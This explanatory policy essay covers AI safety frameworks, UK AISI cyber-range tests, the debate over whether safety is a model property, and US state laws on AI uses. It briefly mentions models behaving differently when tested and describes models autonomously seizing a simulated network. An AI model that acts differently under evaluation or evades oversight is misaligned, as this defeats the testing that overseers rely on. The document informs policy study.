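In February 2026 Anthropic removed from the policy its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Without a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause. Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but gave up the strongest response it had promised if a model crossed one. A company in that position can argue that its own pause would achieve little when a rival is about to release a similar model. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies will take rivals' plans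 into account, but warn against counting the danger from rivals' expected models as part of the background risk, because each company might then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

### Developers grade their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI can also change its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the changes as stricter, but Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment shows that a company can also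 loosen its framework.

Defenders of testing accept much of this objection. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise, and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. It therefore recommends that the law begin with broad principles and leave developers to work out many of the details, while regulators and independent experts monitor that work closely. A regulator may be able to judge whether a company's tests are adequate before the regulator knows enough to prescribe them.

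California can penalise large developers that break their own frameworks, but it cannot enforce a promise that a developer has already removed.

Outside tests check a company's judgement more directly. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder range than The Last Ones, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted attack route. The model is told to take control of the research systems and gets no hints. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion.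 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result supports OpenAI's rating, because the models attacked a hardened network with only a general goal, much as the second condition for Critical describes. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that the network had automated defences but nobody responding to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI plans to correct this in the next version.

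An independent institute can therefore confirm that a model has a dangerous ability without deciding what should be done about it. OpenAI still judged for itself whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check companies' risk estimates or require them to use more varied and independent assessors. A company might, for instance, have a different assessor estimate the risk for each stage of a biological attack, which would make it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

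### What a failed attempt can show

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. On The Last Ones, the models were still completing more steps as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a higher limit to improve their results. In its shorter cyber tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI also stressed that it had measured minimum capabilities in Zero Energy, and said that better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results. Models may also behave differently when tested, which is one reason why OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

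A success in a capability test is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under those conditions, though it may not be able to break into the network of a company with a good security team. When a model fails, the testers may not have found the right tools or allowed enough time.

Developers can allow for this by acting before they have proof. In August OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Acting early reduces the danger from an underestimate, but it means developers will impose burdensome restrictions on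 some models that turn out not to need them.

Repeated testing also helps, since a low score soon goes out of date. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview that came only weeks apart. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend.

Test results can also help people who have no say in whether a model is released. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix software flaws within hours instead of days. The centre expected abilities like Astra's to appear in 2027 in models whose weights anyone can download, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's limits on access to Astra would not apply to those models, so organisations may have only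 a few months to prepare.

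## The criticism that safety depends on the setting, not the model

AISI's tests showed that recent models can take over well-protected simulated networks. Some critics accept such results but argue that neither testing a model nor counting its training operations can establish whether it is safe. They argue that harm depends on what people do with a model's output and what obstacles they face, and that most of this lies outside the model.

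### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a user asks a language model for an email telling an employee about an urgent deadline and asking her to open an attached file. A colleague with a real deadline could send the same words. Anything malicious is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The model could be certain of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails.

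The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
2. The model has no access to most of these facts, and a user who means harm can withhold them.
3. The model's training compute and test scores don't contain these facts either.
4. Therefore, neither its compute nor its scores can settle whether the model is safe.

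Defenders of compute thresholds could accept this conclusion, since they only want to use compute to choose which models to examine. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that defences against misuse must be located mainly outside the model. This claim requires a fourth premise, that defences elsewhere work well enough or that somebody can build ones that do. The premise is plausible for phishing, because email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses have had about two decades to improve and work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

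The same is true of disinformation. A propagandist could ask a fully truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

They limit the claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. At first they included sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They agreed, but still thought it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users far less than refusing to write any email would. By this reasoning,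 a developer can sensibly build a refusal into a model without knowing who is asking, if wrongful refusals do little damage.

They would still test models, using red teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds its model is useful to hackers, and can't prevent that, would have been better off not looking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the Zero Energy results as a warning of this kind.

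### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument part of a broader view of AI as a technology like electricity, whose largest effects will take decades. They said they did not oppose alignment, which here means training a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. It reduces biased outputs and hinders casual attackers, but they considered it insufficient against misuse.

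One possible remedy is to give the model more context, such as access to all of a user's files, which might help it judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have no more access than its task requires, and because attackers could use the model to steal the files.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that the provider verify users and release sensitive answers only to those who qualify. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company's account system then handles the extra information, so the model itself still doesn't need it. This fits the critics' view that safety depends on more than the model, but it also means a developer can control part of the setting.

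Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates misuse from their forecast of slow economic change. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. The danger therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They want governments to invest in this preparation, which they call resilience. Against biological attacks, they suggest tracking dangerous materials and improving the screening of synthetic biology orders. They also suggest exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, in order to find gaps in the controls.

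They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time. They describe schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended, and the US government as poor at the policymaking that resilience requires. So by their own account, many of the defences in the fourth premise don't exist yet.

### The older argument about fairness

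Other researchers made a similar argument about fairness before large language models were in wide use. Computer scientists were trying to make machine-learning models fair by choosing a mathematical definition of fairness and building models that satisfied it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called this a category error, arguing that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that a software tool is only one part of such a system.

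Programmers routinely treat software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues call the mistake of drawing this box too tightly the framing trap. For example, some US courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Its maker might guarantee that racial disparities in treatment will stay below a stated percentage if the court follows certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But judges make the decisions, and they follow some scores and disregard others. If a judge disregards scores more often for one race, the guarantee no longer holds for the outcomes that matter, which are release, bail and detention.

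A definition of fairness that suits one setting may not suit another, because different errors may matter most in each, and mathematics can't determine which ones do. When software that screens job applications wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses her chance at the job, whereas wrongly accepting someone gives the employer a little extra work. In court, the worst mistake may be wrongly labelling a defendant high-risk, because he may then stay in jail.

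Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the software and the judge who reads its scores. They don't ask engineers to model all of society, which would defeat the purpose of simplifying. They also want designers to consider whether to build the tool at all.

The argument carries over to safety less directly, because some physical hazards remain dangerous under almost any social arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* applies it to safety using the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities responded by building a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. The paper warns that reducing the hazard from one component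 at a time, whether a levee or an AI model, may not reduce the harm people suffer. But a levee that holds still keeps water out of the city, even if public services remain weak.

### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and their Google DeepMind colleagues drew on safety engineering to turn the criticism into a testing programme. Older safety methods, developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined processes, examined how each part might fail and added up the results. Engineers found these methods inadequate where people and software interact freely, because the interaction can cause accidents even when every part works.

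Their framework has three layers. Capability evaluation examines the technical system, for example by measuring how often it makes false statements. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, including whether they believe the false statements. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as declining trust in the news media. Some of these effects appear only when many people use a system, and may be too small to detect in any one conversation.

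For a model that can guide weapons work and a model that ranks job applicants, evaluators might ask:

| Layer | Weapons guidance | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Are the instructions correct and complete? | Does the ranking change when only the applicant's name changes? |
| Human interaction | Does a novice get further with the model than with a search engine? | Do recruiters check the ranking or simply approve it? |
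| Systemic impact | Would suppliers refuse to sell the novice the materials? | Do many employers use the same model, so that it rejects the same people everywhere? |

Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and they don't rank the layers or fix their order. They surveyed the available evaluations in October 2023 and found most at the capability layer and few at the other two. Researchers still use the framework, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) presents it as a way to evaluate generative AI.

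A regulator that must act before release will find the third layer the hardest to use. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system's direct effects on society may not be known until people use it, though forecasts and comparable technologies can offer some guidance. Capability tests are available earlier, so defenders of model-level rules can accept all three layers and still want release decisions to depend mainly on the first.

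### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor within two months. He wrote that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the larger system or the setting in which people use it. He thought that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and he saw no use in blanket statements that rule out either approach.

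The two sides partly mean different things by a "property". Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the model alone determines whether it is safe, while O'Keefe claims that changing the model can sometimes make people safer. Both claims can be true, just as good brakes prevent accidents even though a driver can still use a car that has them to run someone over.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, also compare AI models to cars, in support of the critics. In their example, experienced drivers take large Ford pickups through a city at 10 miles an hour, while teenagers drive small Fiats at 90. The small cars are the greater danger, and speed limits apply to both. But governments also set standards for brakes and require special licences for heavy lorries. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny. They would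 also examine whether a model's training data suits its intended use, since a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may perform badly on the records of rural African clinics. A regulator would need information about both the model and the clinic to check this.

### A model that guides weapons work

Suppose a model gives anyone who asks complete and correct instructions for making a nerve agent, and helps when a step goes wrong. The first premise is still strictly true, because a defence laboratory might have a good use for the instructions, but it doesn't hold for practical purposes. Very few people have such a use, and a single misuse could be catastrophic, so the developer can decide not to give the instructions to the general public without knowing anything about the individual user.

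Some invented figures show how nerve-agent instructions differ from phishing. If one request in 100,000 for help with a work email comes from a fraudster who then steals $1,000, the expected harm is one cent per email, which is less than the help is worth to most users. If one request in a million for nerve-agent instructions leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10,000 per answer. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to nude images, where the stakes are much lower.

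One of their replies is that only the harm a model adds should count. In 2024 they said of biological weapons that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. If the attacker would have succeeded without the model, the $10,000 in the example falls to zero. But how much a model adds is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each new generation. In 2026 Anthropic judged that one of its models had reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

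They also observe that most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A model can refuse to write a full weapons protocol and still answer a hundred ordinary laboratory questions from the same person. The first two premises hold for those questions, so refusing the protocol does not make a model safe. A dangerous-capability test can therefore justify denying the public unrestricted access, but a refusal test cannot show that the answers a model still gives are harmless.

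The second premise also weakens as models do more of the work themselves. An AI agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has evidence that the job is malicious. An attacker can respond by dividing the job among several accounts or models, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that even then, a provider reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model judging a single request.

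### A model that ranks job applicants

All three premises hold for hiring software. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 20 of each for interview. The recruiter then interviews 18 of the recommended men and 12 of the recommended women. The women's chance of an interview is 67 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to spot possible discrimination. A regulator that examined only the software would miss this disparity, because the software recommended men and women at the same rate.

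The guideline is also only the first step in the legal test that Selbst and colleagues describe. The employer can then argue that its selection method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective method that discriminated less. A court judging these claims needs to know what the job involves and what alternatives the employer had. Neither a capability score nor a training-compute figure includes that information.

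O'Keefe's claim still applies to some of the problem. If a model ranks identical applications lower when the name suggests that the applicant is Black, the fault may affect every employer who uses it. The developer can find and correct it once, before thousands of recruiters see the rankings. Finding this bias in a test is good reason to fix or withdraw the model, but passing the test doesn't show that any particular employer will hire fairly.

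The two cases also involve different meanings of safety. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) contrasts California's vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial losses, with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also covered discrimination by systems in ordinary use. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Model tests will therefore look more adequate under a law that defines safety as preventing catastrophe than under one that also covers discrimination.

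### Openly released weights

Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned in 2024 that if defences must lie outside the model, publishing a model's weights might not be much more dangerous than keeping them closed. They wanted to compare the two separately for each kind of misuse. Using a framework they had developed with others, they found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent.

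The critics' argument can also count against open release. A company that keeps the weights can verify users, watch for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. These controls are part of the setting, and the company gives them up when it publishes the weights. If safety depends on the setting, publishing the weights can greatly affect safety, and the developer has to decide whether to publish them before release, largely on evidence about what the model can do.

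The effect of publication depends on the use. If the nerve-agent model were published, the only remaining safeguards would be its refusals, which users can train away, and any checks by chemical sellers. Publishing the hiring model would change much less, because the employer would still control how recruiters use the rankings. It could even help by letting outside researchers test the model for bias.

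The dispute has been sharpest in cybersecurity, where the 2024 finding of low added risk predates the models that completed AISI's ranges. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open model with the same abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* replied that they were basing one broad policy on many unknowns, and that the policy could itself weaken cybersecurity. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be confined to well-meaning users.

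Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open weights, and even paid access to capable models, through some form of licensing. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems.

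Organisations were already behind on fixing software flaws. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Mythos and other new models found flaws faster and in greater numbers, but organisations did not fix them any faster. This gives some support to O'Keefe's claim, in a later post in May 2024, that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. A hospital with nobody to install updates doesn't benefit when a model finds a flaw in its software, but an attacker with the same model can use the flaw to break in. A few months' delay in releasing the weights would help the hospital only if somebody used the time to fix the flaw.

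## Two opposed coalitions for regulating uses

If safety depends mostly on the setting in which AI is used, it seems to follow that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. In the United States, two coalitions call for this but want very different laws. Investors, advocates of open models and some technology companies want governments to enforce existing law against people who do harm with AI, and to place few or no duties on developers. Civil-rights, labour and digital-rights groups want new duties for organisations that use AI to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan.

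### Enforcing the law that already exists

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the clearest case for relying on existing law. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), by its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, compares AI to a hammer. If someone injures a person with a hammer, the courts punish the attacker, and legislators see no need to regulate how companies make hammers. US law treated the internet similarly. Legislators put no duties on the technical protocols behind websites and email, but people who used them to break the law were still liable.

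Perault's second argument is that complicated rules hurt competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to them and a startup can't. If the rules leave only a few companies able to build models, consumers will have fewer products to choose from. a16z invests in startups, which it calls "Little Tech", so it would benefit from the policy it recommends.

Perault also argues that rules on development don't directly protect anyone. A fraudster is just as guilty whether or not the developer of the model he used filed the right reports. Most harmful conduct is already illegal, so Perault would rather spend money on enforcement, for instance by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. He would accept new laws that address a risk shown by evidence, if their benefits exceed their costs.

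This reasoning works best for harms that a court can punish or compensate afterwards. It applies poorly to the nerve-agent example because convicting the attacker would not undo a mass poisoning.

a16z does not in fact oppose every duty on developers. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it suggests that a federal technical office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It would also consider requiring developers of base models, the general models on which other products run, to publish a short list of facts. These include who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers and what its intended uses are. For services that minors use, a16z supports parental controls and set procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

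a16z would exempt less powerful models from the disclosure rule, but the roadmap doesn't explain how to identify them. The firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup* objects to the usual methods, compute and training-cost thresholds, because they could cover startups as well as the largest companies.

### New duties before anyone is harmed

Civil-rights and labour groups reply that people can't enforce their rights against a decision they don't understand. A job applicant may not know that software ranked her, and the employer may not know how it works. Colorado state representative Javier Mabrey, quoted in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), said that "black boxes are deciding who gets hired, who gets housing". He wanted people to be able to sue directly instead of depending on the state's attorney general.

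These groups want companies to look for discrimination before it happens. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, defended requirements that companies assess their systems' impact and take care to avoid discrimination. The research institute Data & Society wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems annually and report the results. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, supported private lawsuits because he expected far more violations than the attorney general's office could handle, according to TSS Colorado's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

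Some proposed laws would forbid particular uses of AI. In April 2026, Colorado's House unanimously passed a bill that would bar psychologists and psychotherapists from letting AI systems interact with clients unless a human takes part in real time.

The main objection to impact assessments is the burden they impose. Perault said on Lawfare's podcast that a small company would struggle to assess harmful uses that arise long after its product is on the market. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that an assessment may make sense for a tool with one purpose but makes almost no sense for a model with countless uses. Neither objection is strong for hiring software from a large company. BSA, a trade group whose members include Adobe and Atlassian, promoted its own method for assessing AI bias while it sought changes to Colorado's 2024 bill.

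### The veto of SB 1047

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, one of his reasons was much like the civil-rights groups' argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would have imposed strict standards on even a large system's most basic functions.

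He also argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe or leaving regulation to the federal government, and he noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

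Newsom's veto gave much of the technology industry what it wanted. Gluck (2024) described strong resistance to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* named the Chamber of Commerce among the organisations that had urged him to reject it. Some leading Democrats also opposed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). CFO Dive reported that the bill's supporters included advocacy groups and Hollywood. Newsom justified the veto with an existing argument for regulating high-risk uses, but many opponents disliked the bill for other reasons, such as its burden on developers.

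After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for help with what he called "responsible guardrails for the deployment" of generative AI (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). But California's next frontier law, SB 53, again relied on a compute threshold. It imposed lighter duties than the vetoed bill and applied whether or not a model was used in hiring or medicine.

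### Colorado's law, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, targeted high-risk uses. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year.

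Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 but warned in his signing statement of "a complex compliance regime", according to the University of Denver. Almost immediately, Polis and the attorney general, together with the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns.

Legislators failed to agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session in August. Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) describes two competing bills. Industry backed one that Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* calls a near-total repeal with minimal disclosure requirements. Consumer groups backed Rodriguez's bill, which reduced the burden on businesses and state agencies but kept protections against discrimination. More than 100 companies and organisations hired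 about 150 lobbyists to influence it. Oduro, who manages policy at Data & Society, says industry objected especially to making developers responsible for the effects of their systems.

Opposition also came from outside industry. The state's budget director estimated that the law would cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Legislators eventually changed Rodriguez's bill so that it only delayed the law, from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

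Polis then formed a working group of business, labour, consumer and legal representatives. The group met in private, and all its members approved a draft in March 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. xAI argued that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague to be constitutional, according to CFO Dive. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered whether to block it.

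The working group's draft became SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act before it took effect. The new law requires companies to tell people when automated technology influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable result and offer a chance to have it reconsidered. It does not include a duty of care against discrimination or require risk-management programmes or impact assessments. The House passed the bill by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

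The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that nobody spoke against the bill at its first hearing, though many witnesses wanted changes. Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, a disability-rights coalition, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association. Those seeking amendments included labour groups, Consumer Reports, Data & Society and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president also praised the bill's balance.

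The witnesses who wanted changes disagreed about whether to make the bill stricter or more lenient. The bill gave companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could sue, a right due to end in 2030. The union CWA Local 7799 wanted to remove that right, which it said would weaken workers' protection against discrimination. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, wanted to keep it after 2030 to help small developers adjust. Another industry group, TechNet, wanted companies to give rejected applicants less detail about the data behind a decision because it might reveal trade secrets.

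The groups that supported the compromise described it differently. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that the ACLU called it an important step towards helping people understand how these systems affect them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) focused on the safety and testing requirements it removed. Even Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the second had "no testing, no requirements". He blamed technology companies' spending and also cited the Trump administration's different approach to regulating AI (Woodruff, 2026, *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*).

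### One rejected applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose hiring software ranks a qualified applicant too low, and the employer rejects her. The table compares what would happen if a government relied on existing law, as a16z recommends, and under each of Colorado's laws. The 2024 act was closer to what civil-rights and labour groups wanted, although some also wanted audits and private lawsuits.

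| | a16z's approach | Colorado's 2024 act, never in force | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be liable | The employer, and anyone else whom existing law covers | The employer and the developer, if they neglect their duties | The employer and the developer, for neglecting their duties or for unlawful discrimination |
| What somebody must prove | That the rejection broke existing law, such as a ban on discrimination | For the state: that a company failed to take reasonable care or neglected another duty | For the state: that a company neglected a duty, such as giving notice. For the applicant: unlawful discrimination |
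| What companies owe before any harm | Nothing specific to hiring, though developers of powerful base models may have to publish basic facts | Reasonable care, yearly impact assessments, risk management and public disclosures | Notice to applicants, and documents from the developer telling the employer about the software's uses and limits |
| What the employer owes after the rejection | Whatever existing law already requires | A chance to appeal | An explanation within 30 days and, on request, correction of wrong facts and human review |

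If the software misread her licence as expired, existing discrimination law would probably not help her, because a mistaken decision isn't necessarily discriminatory. Colorado's 2026 law would let her correct the licence record and ask a person to reconsider the decision. The employer has to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026) notes that she couldn't demand a correction to the score itself, because the right to correction covers facts and excludes opinions and predictions.

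A discriminatory ranking would raise a different problem. Suppose the software marks people down for career breaks, and women take more of them. Her file would contain no errors for her to correct. To win a discrimination case, she might need to show a pattern across many applicants, using data held by the employer and the developer. The impact assessments in the 2024 act might have revealed that pattern before she applied. The 2026 law requires both companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, but doesn't require them to test for bias.

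If she did win, the court would divide responsibility between the employer and the developer according to their fault. If damages were $50,000 and the developer was 70 per cent at fault, the developer's share would be $35,000 and the employer's $15,000. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law also voids contract terms that make one company cover the liability for another's discrimination. A large developer therefore can't use its contract to pass its share on to a small employer.

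a16z could answer that the prospect of paying $35,000 gives the developer a reason to test its software without being told to. That is plausible if applicants can find out enough to sue, and Colorado's explanation requirement should help them do so. But testing can also create evidence against the company that does it. The 2024 act dealt with this by giving companies a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. The 2026 law dropped that incentive along with the testing requirements.

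### How much business accepted

Colorado's 2026 law offers some evidence of whether people who say "regulate uses, not models" accept rules on uses once legislators write them. The state's technology association welcomed the law as workable, and the Colorado Chamber's president said it addressed the interests of businesses and consumers. Both groups accepted new legal duties beyond the enforcement of existing laws. But they did so after legislators had removed the duties to assess systems in advance, and after business leaders had fought to keep private lawsuits out.

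The 2024 act was an imperfect test of support for regulating uses because it also put duties on developers, which a company could consistently oppose while favouring rules on uses. But objections to those duties don't explain opposition to the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the act required of deployers.

Arguments over the new law continued while the attorney general wrote its rules. On 26 October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must comply, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that this promise would not bind later decisions and gave companies nothing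 definite to plan around. He also asked for a published estimate of compliance costs and a narrower test of when software influences a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that other business groups pressed for changes that day.

A business can ask for time to comply without opposing a law, and rules that arrive shortly before they take effect are hard for any business to follow. Enforcement may start late anyway. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) describes a court order that lets xAI wait until the rules are final before asking the court to block enforcement. The attorney general must then hold off on enforcement until 14 days after the ruling.

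### Critics who want rules at both levels

Some of the best-known critics of a narrowly technical approach to AI want the law to cover both models and their uses. In April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a group of them published the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. Its lead authors included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The European Commission's original proposal had effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. The group asked the EU to cover these developers, and 57 people and institutions signed the brief in support.

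AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* argues that general-purpose models carry risks into many products, and that the companies using those products cannot deal with the risks effectively "at the application layer". An employer that buys hiring software can't redesign the underlying model or inspect the data used to train it. The paper calls for regulation throughout the product's life, including development. It argues that the law should hold developers accountable for their data and design choices, and should not let them escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

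This contradicts a16z's position. A law that regulates only employers holds each of them responsible for a fault that only the developer can properly fix.

The 2023 brief argued for a broad definition of general-purpose AI that covered more than chatbots and large language models, but it did not argue for compute thresholds. It also warned against narrow evaluations that companies could treat as a formality, and called for civil society and outside researchers to help choose better ones.

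Oduro, writing about Colorado, is similarly ready to support both kinds of law. She lists SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act alongside laws on automated decisions as measures that business lobbyists tried to stall, weaken or block by warning of lost innovation. For her, whether companies face binding rules matters more than whether those rules target models or uses.

### The fight over state laws

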